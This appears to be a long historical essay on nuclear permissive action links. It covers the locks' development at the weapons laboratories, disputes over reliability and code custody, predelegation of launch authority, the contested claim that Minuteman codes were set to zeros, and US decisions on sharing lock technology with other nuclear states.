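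This approach came from the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists began working on it in 1961. Marvin Gustavson, who led the research, wanted a joint safety report by the three weapons laboratories that year to endorse it strongly. Stevens, who was coordinating the report, tried to have Gustavson's section removed. Gustavson replied that he would not tone it down any further and that Livermore would withdraw its support if it were removed. The report kept a sentence recommending research into making weapons "more tamper-resistant".

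Kennedy's 1962 order then required the laboratories to develop such mechanisms, and in 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved the work to Sandia. Stein and Feaver report that by 1964 the designers had shown that the approach would work, but there was no customer for it. Stevens recalls that Sandia finished the development projects by late 1965, shelved the technology and disbanded the design team, while the division of attackers turned to non-weapon uses of the technology. The protection reached the stockpile later, in weapons with category D and F locks.

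The troops guarding a weapon may also need to disable it before an enemy takes it. In the early 1960s their main method was to fasten explosive charges to every weapon in a depot and set them off. Stevens watched troops rehearse this in Europe and was astonished at how much damage a real demolition would do to everything nearby. Most weapons with category D or F locks therefore have a command disablement system, which lets an authorised crew disable critical parts. Stevens defines this as making a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat", which is a more modest aim than destroying it permanently.

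### How strong are the later locks?

Stein and Feaver made the boldest public claim for the locks in 1987. They reported a then-current belief that a thief who had the weapon, a set of drawings and "the technical capability of one of the national laboratories" still could not set it off without the code. In 1976, Admiral Gerald Miller had been much more cautious, telling a House subcommittee that the government had developed the locks to "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation".

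The two statements are compatible because they cover different equipment. Miller was describing the whole family of devices, many of them old, while Stein and Feaver meant the locks with a tamper response. The 1989 report to the president also called the older combination locks "much more vulnerable to defeat" than categories D and F. That comparison does not mean the newer locks are impossible to defeat. In 1996, when category F had long been in service, the Department of Defense still wrote only of delaying a deliberate attempt to detonate a weapon.

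Stein and Feaver were right to assume that a thief would have drawings of the weapon, since a lock that relied on a secret design would have been vulnerable from the start. While working on the 1961 safety report, Stevens noticed that the armed services' manuals and training courses explained the weapons' electrical systems in extreme detail. He considered this an Achilles heel and added an appendix on the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons, covering what they disclosed and how many copies the government planned to distribute.

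Outsiders can't test the claim about the later locks. Miller repeatedly declined to give the subcommittee details because they were highly classified. The censor removed a passage from the released copy of the 1989 report, just after the description of category D's limit on tries. The public record doesn't show what the tamper sensors detect, how often they fail or how long the best attackers had with the final designs. There is also no public case of a thief trying to defeat one of these locks on a stolen weapon, so their record in service proves little about how hard they are to bypass.

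In *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2006), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin made the most careful attempt to work out the design from open sources, though he described his account as speculation. He thinks the government has used several designs, with electromechanical switches in the older locks and at least some electronics in category F. He doubts that the locks directly use public-key cryptography, the technique behind digital signatures, because codes of six or twelve digits are too short for any known version of it. Bellovin later obtained Agnew's memo of January 1961, which confirmed part of his account. He has no comparable document for the later locks, and Sandia classified some of its own attempts to defeat them as top secret.

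## Did the locks make weapons less likely to work when ordered?

Most senior American officers opposed the locks, because a device that stops a thief would also stop an American crew that didn't have the code. The armed services, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and General Norstad in Europe all objected, as did General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's bombers and long-range missiles. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." They put readiness first and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given what the forces there had to be able to do.

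A lock could stop a crew from using a weapon if its parts failed or if the crew never received the code. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried mainly about the code. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy so on 18 September 1962, three months after Kennedy ordered the locks, at a closed hearing whose transcript the National Security Archive has published. Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and American forces might find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said, by a device that the government had hurried through. He was about to succeed Norstad in Europe, where he might have had to fight with the locked weapons himself.

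The communications were poor. Representative Holifield, who chaired the hearing, recalled a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that better links would be working by the end of the year.

A lock would also stop aircraft commanders from attacking on their own if the order never came. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Marvin Stern of the Pentagon told him that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top command in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, leaving nobody to order a strike. But Stern had found that the military did not worry about this, because they assumed that aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, would realise a war was on and attack.

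Stern thought this was a bad plan because uncoordinated attacks would miss many targets and a commander might mistake an accident for the start of a war. One bomber base was only 40 miles from the headquarters in Omaha, close enough for a crew on alert to see a mushroom cloud there. But for officers who counted on their crews' initiative, a lock made the loss of a headquarters much more serious, because crews who could previously have fought on without orders would now have weapons they couldn't use.

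Even the members of Congress who had asked for locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee wanted protection against saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" at allied bases. The committee saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might obstruct or delay a legitimate launch. It also wanted experience with the devices before the government installed them everywhere.

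### Where the risk moved

Wiesner had already answered part of the objection in his White House memo to Kennedy. He wrote that people now generally agreed that such simple equipment would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. The remaining issue was "a communication and management problem", whose difficulty depended on how high up the chain of command the government kept the numbers that opened the locks. Anywhere that could receive the order to fire could also receive the number. In an emergency, the government could give the number to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready as one without a lock.

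A simple calculation shows what he meant. Suppose that a weapon has a 0.90 chance of working and that the code has a 0.95 chance of arriving in time. These figures are only illustrative. If the two are independent, the chance that the weapon works when someone orders its use is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

If the lock mechanism fails once in a thousand times, the chance that the weapon works when ordered falls only to about 0.854. But if an attack on headquarters reduces the chance of the code arriving to 0.5, the overall chance falls to 0.45, even though the weapon itself is just as reliable.

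The calculation overstates the lock's drawback in one respect, because a crew needs an order as well as a code. If both travel in the same message, a crew that misses the code also misses the order, and would have had no authority to fire even an unlocked weapon. In that case the lock prevents no authorised launches, only those that Stern's loyal commanders would have made on their own initiative. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether preventing those launches counts as a loss of reliability.

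In another respect, the calculation understates the lock's risk, because many weapons can fail at once. If a hundred weapons each have an independent 5 per cent chance of not receiving their code, the force will probably lose about five. But if all hundred depend on one headquarters for their codes, a single explosion there can disable them all. The average loss may be the same in both cases, but an enemy can plan to attack the headquarters. Wiesner's reply therefore did not fully answer Lemnitzer's warning about headquarters.

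Wiesner was also a little optimistic about the equipment. Stevens reports that the batteries and battery chargers for the locks later developed reliability problems in the field. Two Sandia engineers there, Gene Ives and Ken Flynn, helped the troops sort out faulty hardware and procedures and sent back information that led to design changes. They also had to calm what Stevens calls extreme resentment among some of the military.

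The Pentagon still keeps the two parts of the calculation separate. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined an instruction from 2020 that governs how US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations, measures reliability. The armed services must estimate the chance that a crew will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit the weapon, including operating any permissive action link. However, the command uses this figure only to spot problems and trends. Its estimate of the chance that a weapon will reach its target is

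survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × avoidance of terrain on the way.

This product leaves out the order and the code, so in the earlier example planners are working with 0.90 when the chance of a successful strike is 0.855. Hayes argues that this omission may give commanders false confidence and make a president readier to use nuclear weapons. The real values are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is. The instruction requires tests of some communications. For one radio link between aircraft and missile silos, it rates 99 per cent connectivity as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. But these tests are done in peacetime, so they don't measure how well the links would work in the war Lemnitzer was talking about.

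### A safety device that failed in storage

The military had good reason to distrust added parts. The W47, the warhead on the first Polaris submarine missiles, entered service in 1960 with a safety device that made many of the warheads useless.

Shortly before the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, a test showed that setting off the warhead's explosive at a single point, as an accident might, produced a nuclear explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. The suspension ruled out the tests that engineers needed to develop a safer design. Instead, they improvised by putting a wire containing boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, inside the nuclear core to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor would pull the wire out as the warhead armed.

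The wire tended to become brittle in storage. It could then break or stick when the motor pulled it, leaving enough behind to make the warhead a dud. Estimates of the share of warheads that would fail ranged from 50 to 75 per cent, and the laboratory had to rebuild the part that contained the wire. In May 1962 a submarine had fired a Polaris missile with a live W47, which exploded at full strength, but its makers had modified the warhead before the test, so its success was weak evidence that stored warheads would work.

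The W47's wire was not a permissive action link, so its failure is only indirect evidence about locks. A lock adds nothing to the nuclear core, and crews could test the code beforehand on later types. But the case shows that a safety device can disable most of a force, and that its designers may not find out until the weapons are in service.

The relevance of such early failures to later weapons is disputed. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) reviewed problems with 14 designs dating from 1958 onwards and concluded that these problems had little if any relevance to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. Specialists at a workshop described by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) still disagreed about adding safety and security features to existing warheads. Some thought that past tests and a better understanding of the weapons allowed engineers to make such changes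 with confidence, while others thought aggressive changes to the nuclear part of a warhead were unwise. Locks confined to the electrical system avoid changes to the nuclear part, which are the most worrying.

### Why commanders came round

The military eventually accepted the locks because they made it easier to move weapons around. A few enemy warheads can destroy a depot whose location the enemy knows, so in a crisis commanders want to scatter its weapons. General Partridge's task force had warned in 1961 that NATO's command posts and communications were dangerously vulnerable, and feared that an attack might destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone could authorise their use. But scattered weapons have fewer guards and are easier to seize, which gives political leaders a reason to keep them in the depot. If the weapons have locks, leaders can let commanders scatter them sooner.

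This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an unlocked weapon has to stay in its depot, where it has a 0.50 chance of surviving an attack, while a locked one can be moved to the woods, where its chance is 0.80. The unlocked weapon survives and works with a probability of 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The locked weapon also needs its code, but its probability is still higher, at 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684.

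So the Joint Chiefs were right that a lock can only reduce the chance that a single weapon in a fixed place works, but they were wrong about the force as a whole if the lock allowed them to deploy it more safely. That benefit depends on the weapons being dispersed and on the code reaching the scattered units, which may be harder to contact. Kennedy's 1962 decision to resume shipments to allied forces rested on a similar bargain.

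### Opening the locks early

Commanders could also avoid the risk of a missing code by opening the lock before they needed the weapon. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command who had served in the bomber force's airborne command post, writes in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that the locks protected bombs in storage, but crews opened the locks when they loaded the bombs onto bombers on alert. From then on, a coded switch in the cockpit controlled the bomb bay. A crew still needed a code, but a thief who got a bomb off the aircraft would have found its lock open.

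A president might do something similar on a larger scale during a war. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a president who orders a small nuclear strike while being evacuated from the White House. Because communications may soon fail, the president has good reason to send codes for further strikes along with the first order, and perhaps a universal code that unlocks all the missiles. Crews and command posts could then launch more weapons without further approval. To lock the missiles again, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes and couriers would have to carry them to every base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines might need days or weeks to return to port.

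Blair and his co-authors conclude that no system can combine wartime flexibility with tight control, and recommend relying less on limited nuclear strikes. Their scenario shows that a government can make up for unreliable communications only by giving up some of the locks' protection.

### American submarines

The United States made its largest exception to the use of locks for missiles at sea. A submarine on patrol is unlikely to fall into enemy hands, no foreign troops have custody of its weapons, and it is hard to contact reliably. Locks would therefore have protected against a smaller danger than in Europe, and the risk that the code would not arrive would have been greater. The Navy used locks mainly for weapons ashore, such as nuclear depth charges.

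According to Blair and colleagues, warheads for submarine missiles have permissive action links today, but technicians unlock them before fitting them to the missile, so the crew doesn't need a code for the warhead itself. For decades the Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and most of the crew. One officer could not launch a missile alone, but nothing physically prevented a whole crew from launching one without an order.

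The Navy tightened these arrangements in the 1990s. Blair reports that a secret Pentagon investigation found a way for hackers to take over the main radio station that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. Submarines are hard to find, so their crews have time to wait. The Air Force did not make the same change for the crews of its land-based Minuteman missiles, because a delay during a surprise attack might allow the missiles to be destroyed before launch.

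By 1997 the Navy was planning to add use controls to its missile submarines, and it has since done so. A crew now receives an unlock code with the order, and two senior officers have to take the firing key from a safe. A submarine crew takes 15 to 20 minutes to arm, target and fire its missiles, compared with two to seven minutes for a crew on land. The Navy had long resisted codes partly because submarines are hard to contact, but sending a code with the order adds little to that difficulty.

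### British weapons

Britain chose not to put coded locks on its own nuclear weapons, although Kennedy's order covered American weapons assigned to British forces. Until 1998, the Royal Air Force kept nuclear bombs that a person could arm by turning a small cylindrical key, like one for a bicycle lock. Sir Solly Zuckerman, a government scientific adviser, had recommended permissive action links in the 1960s. The Royal Navy objected that it would be offensive to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders.

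Britain's remaining nuclear weapons are on submarines, whose crews can launch without a code from shore. Several people must act together to launch, and each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Britain may have only one of these submarines at sea at a time, so if launching required a code, losing it could disable the entire deterrent. Rear Admiral John Gower, in a 2019 report summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *permissive action link* archive, emphasises the many radio paths, frequencies and backup systems that would carry the prime minister's order. These make the order less likely to be lost, but they do not stop a crew that decides to launch without it.

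Nobody has launched a British missile without authority, but this is weak evidence that trust prevents unauthorized launches as well as locks do. Such launches would be extremely rare under either system, and a small professional force on submarines faces fewer dangers than thousands of weapons at allied airfields.

### Why officers and civilians disagreed

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) explains the quarrel over locks as part of a wider problem of civilian control. Officers and elected leaders both accept the always/never rule, but they have different responsibilities. Officers have to fight the war, so they most fear a weapon that fails when they need it. They also tend to trust their own troops and prefer leaders to delegate control to the military. Elected leaders have to answer for the political consequences of an unauthorised explosion and cannot watch every unit, so they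 prefer what Feaver calls assertive control, in which rules and devices keep the ability to fire under civilian control. A coded lock lets them exercise that control from thousands of miles away.

The theory fits Lemnitzer and Kennedy well, but critics can point to civilians who put "always" first. Holifield's committee agreed with Lemnitzer about locks on American ships. President Eisenhower wrote letters authorizing generals and admirals to launch nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end this arrangement, which Blair says they saw as "an unauthorized launch waiting to happen". But Kennedy was reluctant to overrule a famous general, and he neither renewed the letters nor revoked them. Some officers also put "never" first, as the Navy did when it told submarine crews to be wary of unexpected orders.

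These cases suggest that people's positions depend at least as much on the danger they have in mind as on whether they serve in the military. Vipin Narang, a political scientist whose work the Institute for Security and Technology also summarises, argues that the leaders of every nuclear state give up sole control over the ability to use its weapons at some point, and that the question is when. Feaver's theory allows for this, since he expects leaders to delegate more when they fear a sudden attack. But it means that some of the military's opposition came from practical problems that better radios and longer warning could reduce. Lemnitzer's complaint about vulnerable headquarters concerned one such problem. Another was the need to move weapons out of their depots, which eventually gave commanders their own reason to want the locks.

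## Who held the codes, and were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The military holds the codes that unlock American nuclear weapons, and the president does not carry them. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in a letter published as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) that the president's codes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make a missile physically ready for launch. Military commands hold both the codes that authenticate an order and the codes that unlock the missiles. Many commanders have them, so an enemy can't prevent a launch just by destroying the top headquarters.

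A code protects a weapon only if few people know it. Blair's most famous claim is that the Minuteman code was eight zeros until 1977, so every crew knew it. The Air Force denies this.

### Making and guarding the codes

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, produces codes for the land-based missiles. According to *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, the NSA and US Strategic Command supply the codes that crews need to enable and launch a Minuteman.

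The NSA also produces the code on the president's identification card, the "biscuit", reportedly with a machine that generates a new code every day. Knight-Boyle collects stories of presidents losing the card. Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket, and Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in the rubbish. Someone who found a current card might have tried to impersonate the president to a command centre.

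In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* reported that missile crews had to dial in a code to enable their missiles and that only the president or his successors had the numbers. The crews did need a code from outside by then, but according to Blair it came from military commanders.

The codes for permissive action links went fairly far down the chain of command, though not as far as the officers in charge of individual weapons. Some air bases kept the codes, apparently in encrypted form, and in an emergency they were among the first things the staff had to destroy. A base about to be overrun may hold both the weapons and the codes to unlock them, and burning a few documents is much quicker than moving the bombs.

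In an underground Minuteman control centre, two officers shared custody of the launch keys and the documents for authenticating orders. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2019), which draws on information from Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, describes a small red box with two combination locks. Each officer put his own lock on the box at the start of a shift, so neither could open it alone. Split combinations on some early weapon locks also prevented one person from opening them alone.

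The codes for authenticating a launch order worked only once, and nobody could see them until the crew opened their container. If someone damaged a container, the codes inside immediately became invalid. Crews also put seals on the panels and switches for enabling and launching missiles. At every shift change, they used a special viewer to check the seals for tampering or counterfeits.

These precautions depended on people staying alert. In July 2008 three officers from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force removed them from missile duty, docked their pay for two months, and disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders.

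### How many people should have the code?

Donald Cotter described the central problem of code custody in a 1987 chapter on the safety and security of nuclear weapons. Giving the codes to too many people could weaken control over the weapons, but keeping them in too few places meant the codes might not survive an enemy attack. Planners gave the codes' survival a high priority. Communications security experts at the Department of Defense designed a system for passing codes to the forces during a crisis and taking back control afterwards.

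A simple model shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that *n* headquarters hold the code. Each has a probability *s* of surviving an attack and a probability *q* of leaking the code in peacetime. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least one headquarters with the code survives is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*,

and the chance that the code leaks from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

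With invented values of 0.5 for survival and 0.01 for a leak, the results are:

| Headquarters with the code | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 18% |

The first few extra headquarters greatly improve the chance that the code survives. Going from ten to twenty barely improves that chance but nearly doubles the risk of a leak. The model overestimates survival because an enemy who knows where the headquarters are can attack them all at once. Adding buildings at known addresses may therefore help less than putting some command posts on aircraft. Knight-Boyle reports that an airborne command post is always ready to take off within minutes, and that the aircraft move between randomly chosen bases.

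Splitting control between people reduces the danger from a single traitor. If each of two people has a 1 per cent chance of betraying the system, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But both must be present when the government needs them. If each is available 95 per cent of the time, the pair is available only about 90 per cent.

The Minuteman force eased this problem by letting any two of several crews launch the missiles. A squadron has 50 missiles and five control centres, each with a crew of two. A crew casts a "vote" to launch when both members turn their keys and switches together, and two votes are enough. If each control centre has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that two particular centres both survive is 25 per cent, but the chance that at least two of the five survive is 81 per cent.

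The Air Force also planned for having only one crew left. Blair explains in his letter that a single crew could launch all 50 missiles if the other control centres were destroyed or their crews did nothing to stop it. This exception makes the force harder to disable, but it means two officers could sometimes do what normally takes four. Blair thought that confusion, sabotage or crews asleep with their alarms off might leave one crew's launch vote unopposed.

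### Permission in advance

A commander who has the codes still needs authority to use them. For much of the Cold War, presidents gave some commanders that authority in advance, a practice called predelegation.

In 1948 President Harry Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The bombs had no locks then, so Truman kept them in civilian custody.

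President Dwight Eisenhower worried that an attack might come too fast for commanders to ask permission. In April 1956 he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he gave generals and admirals broader authority, which applied to major attacks and also covered cases where there was no time to contact him. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

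Kennedy left the instructions in place. Standing orders code-named Furtherance, in force from 1957 to 1968, went further by requiring an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, all the advisers who met with Lyndon Johnson about the orders recommended major changes, and he agreed. The new orders removed some of the automatic responses and required commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

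Later presidents delegated less and less. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal delegation to 1992, although many details are still secret. Until then, the commander of North American air defence could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the United States or Canada under strict conditions, after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually decided the risks of delegation outweighed the benefits. Better warning systems and communications had also made it easier to wait for the president.

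Predelegation gave the military a reason to hold the unlocking codes itself, because commanders can't use their authority to fire if their weapons stay locked. But this also made it harder for a launch crew to know who had given an order. The crew can check that a message contains the right codes, which shows that the sender had access to them but not whether the president gave the order. Blair pointed out that in many wartime scenarios the sender could have been a military commander acting without the president.

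### Changing the Minuteman codes

The Air Force changes the codes for its Minuteman missiles every year. Until recently, maintenance teams had to take the new codes to each of the 450 launch sites. In *A Report from the Alert Force*, Alston (2011), who commanded the missile force, called this its most challenging annual peacetime operation. He described weeks of planning and hundreds of specialists working at once while the missiles stayed on alert.

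In 2024, after an upgrade that took two decades, crews changed the codes across the entire force from their control centres for the first time. According to MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024), which reprints an Air Force announcement, the new method saved about 70,000 hours of work in four months. It also cut the time launch sites stood open by 1,800 hours a year, and the time codes spent in transit by 360 hours.

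The Air Force says this improves security as well as efficiency, which is plausible because a thief could take advantage of an open site or a code in transit. But the new method also makes the system more dependent on encryption. Interfering with a code change used to require physical access to a site or a courier, whereas now a flaw in the encrypted link could in principle affect many missiles at once.

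### Bombers with unlocked weapons

Guarding a code carefully doesn't help once someone has used it to open the lock, as crews did when they loaded bombs onto bombers on alert. On the B-1, the permissive action links had to be open before takeoff because the bomber's designers had left out the equipment for entering a weapon's code from the cockpit, apparently to save money. Once the links were open, only the aircraft's own coded switch kept the crew from using the weapons.

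### The claim about eight zeros

To launch a Minuteman, the crew first enables the missile, which makes it ready to accept a launch command, and then turns the keys to send that command. One of the officers Wiese interviewed compared enabling the missile to cocking a pistol.

The dispute about the zeros concerns the first step, which used a launch-enable code for the missile, not a code for a lock inside the warhead. Blair nonetheless called the controls permissive action links. The Department of Defense's definition of the term is broad enough to allow this, but the official lists of warhead locks do not include the Minuteman panel.

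In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recalled asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara said he had personally made sure the missiles had them. Blair told him that the locks existed but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," and asked who had authorised it.

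According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had quietly set the locks to zeros to get around the safeguard. Under his launch checklist, the crew had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in a digit other than zero. He wrote that SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. In his 2008 letter he added that commanders had feared an attack on headquarters would leave nobody to send the codes. If so, SAC had resolved Cotter's trade-off by giving every crew the code. An attack on headquarters could no longer make the code unavailable, but the lock also gave no protection against the crews themselves.

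The story attracted little notice until 2013, when it spread widely online and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for an explanation. The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014). According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the military also explained that enabling and launching were separate processes, and that two control centres had to command the launch with codes they did not store.

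### The manuals and the 1977 history

Blair responded in a paper dated 1 March 2015, which quoted the June 1973 revision of an unclassified Minuteman manual (Blair 2015). The manual includes a picture of a panel with eight small wheels for entering digits, and the instruction that under normal conditions the wheels "will be set at 00000000." To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a triangular switch on the panel 45 degrees to the right. The panel then passed a "secure code" to a second panel, which transmitted the enable command. The launch checklist had no step for entering a new number before turning the switch.

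In the equivalent checklist from a manual revised in March 1978, a crew member does have to insert an "unlock code" with the wheels before turning the switch. The normal setting had also changed, from eight zeros to P7P7P7P7P7P7.

The two manuals alone do not prove that the procedure changed between 1973 and 1978, because their missile designations show that the first covers the Minuteman II and the second covers the Minuteman III. The two models could have had different procedures at the same time.

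SAC's own history for 1977, since declassified, largely removes this doubt. It describes Rivet Save, a programme meant to let the Minuteman force operate with fewer people. Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history, reports that the programme cut the number of crew members by a third. It also shortened a tour of duty from 36 hours to 24 and let one officer sleep in the control centre while the other kept watch.

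Under an earlier, stricter rule, both officers had to stay awake in the control centre while a second crew rested above ground until it was time to swap. The two officers were supposed to watch each other so that neither could tamper with the equipment alone. Blair wrote that crews had often slept on duty anyway, but once SAC officially allowed it, a sleeping officer could no longer count as a safeguard.

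To prevent an officer from launching without authorisation, SAC withheld a code the officer would need. According to the passage Blair quotes from the history, SAC had to remove the launch enable code from the launch control centre (LCC) to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability". It then installed a new panel that could enable a missile only after the crew received an unlock code, which would arrive in the message ordering the launch.

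This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it comes from SAC and describes the equipment before the change. If SAC had to remove the enable code from the control centres in 1977, the code must have been there until then, and crews could have enabled their missiles without hearing from anyone outside.

According to the history, SAC's stated purpose for the change was to compensate for letting crew members sleep. Blair's campaign may also have had some influence. He had left the Air Force in 1974 and spent years urging it to use the locks. In 1977 he published an article with Garry Brewer on the danger of terrorists seizing control of missiles, and the locks came into use the same year. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* suggests that this was no coincidence. But new equipment for the whole missile force would have taken time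 to design and build, so the work had probably started before the article appeared.

### The crew members who disagree

Some veterans reject Blair's account. Michael Maggelet, who worked on permissive action links for the Air Force in Europe but not in a Minuteman crew, calls the idea of all-zero launch codes ridiculous in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2019). He objects that the Minuteman panel has only six code wheels, so it could not have shown eight zeros. An anonymous reader of Today I Found Out who claimed to have handled the panels also remembered six wheels.

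They may be remembering the panel installed in 1977. Its normal setting is "P7" repeated six times, which would fit six wheels. The picture in the 1973 manual shows eight wheels. The number of wheels therefore counts against Blair only if the memories come from before the change.

Another anonymous reader, who claimed to have left the alert force in 1975, confirmed that the panel had eight wheels and that the checklist specified zeros, but did not think the zeros were a code. According to this reader, the panel gave SAC the option of requiring a code, which SAC had not yet used. The wheels had to show some number, so the checklist specified zeros. The reader also recalled a 1972 checklist for the aircraft that could launch Minuteman missiles, which specified 01234567.

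If that memory is accurate, it suggests that the number on the wheels was a standard setting rather than a secret that the missile checked. But the aircraft had its own equipment, which may have worked differently. Blair insisted that the missiles would not accept a launch command unless the wheels were at zero. The passages he quotes don't cover what would have happened if a crew had dialled a different number, so they don't settle the matter.

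Both former crew members say that a crew before 1977 left the wheels at a number printed in its checklist and turned the switch, without needing a code from headquarters. They disagree about whether to call this a lock with a useless combination or a lock that nobody had turned on.

The same distinction may explain how the Air Force could deny the claim. The 1973 manual refers to a "secure code" that the panel released when the crew turned the switch. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes a decoder inside each missile, with its own settings, that recognised the enable command. So the code that reached the missile was probably a secret number stored in the equipment, and the zeros were only the setting on the wheels. The denial could then be literally true but still mislead anyone asking whether crews needed a code from outside. Blair also complained that the Air Force told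 Congress about a procedure for receiving codes in the 1970s without mentioning that it began only in 1977.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons scholar, reviewed Blair's information and concluded that Blair was right about "the major historical narrative". Lewis meant that the Air Force, and SAC in particular, had generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make weapons harder to use in a war. This supports Blair's explanation of SAC's motives, but it isn't direct evidence of who decided to leave the wheels at zero.

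### How long the zeros lasted

Popular versions of the story exaggerate how long the zeros were in use. Today I Found Out gives nearly two decades, and the reports that prompted Congress's question gave 1962 to 1977. But the first Minuteman missiles had no code wheels.

According to Cannon's *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2018), the control centre in the original system kept each missile safe by sending a continuous tone down a cable to its site. A panel in the control centre had ten toggle switches, one for each missile. Flipping a switch stopped the tone and armed that missile for launch without a code.

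The Air Force replaced these panels in a modernisation programme that ran from the late 1960s into the early 1970s, so the zeros can have lasted about ten years at most, and less at bases that received the new panels later. Blair's description of a code of zeros at the height of the Cold War's nuclear crises can't apply to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The first Minuteman missiles had just gone on alert then, and they had even less technical protection than Blair claimed.

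This also complicates the story about McNamara, who left office in early 1968, when the modernisation had barely begun. Most of the missiles deployed in his time therefore had no coded panel that SAC could have set to zeros. He may have approved the new panels and assumed that crews would need a secret code to use them, or his memory may have been wrong after more than 35 years. Today I Found Out also accuses SAC of directly violating a presidential order, but Kennedy's order of June 1962 did not apply to the Minuteman force.

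A launch before 1977 still required the keys, and normally votes from two crews, while other crews could try to block it, so one officer could not have started a war by turning a switch. According to Today I Found Out, Blair warned in a 1977 article that four people working together could launch the missiles. The safeguards against this were the screening of officers, the locks on the red box and the willingness of other crews to intervene.

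The documents Blair quotes do not show who chose the setting or whether any president knew that crews could enable the missiles without a code from outside. Blair's claim that SAC deliberately defeated a safeguard and hid this from the White House rests mainly on his own testimony. The former crew member's explanation, that SAC bought a lock and saw no need to use it, fits the manuals equally well.

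## Why did the United States share the locks with some nuclear states and not others?

An unauthorised launch by a Soviet officer could have killed as many Americans as one ordered by Moscow, so the United States had a selfish reason to want coded locks on its rivals' weapons. But it shared them unevenly. It told the Soviet Union about the locks within months of Kennedy's 1962 order. It turned down a Chinese request for help in the 1980s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan a lot of nuclear security equipment, but no permissive action links.

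Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He used interviews and archival records to compare American dealings with the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. The United States helped the Soviet Union and Russia but did not give China or Pakistan the locks.

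Ding's explanation starts with the tacit knowledge that a complex lock requires, which engineers pick up by working with the device and find hard to write down. Even American troops had needed help from Sandia's engineers with their locks, and a foreign laboratory with only a diagram would not have had that help.

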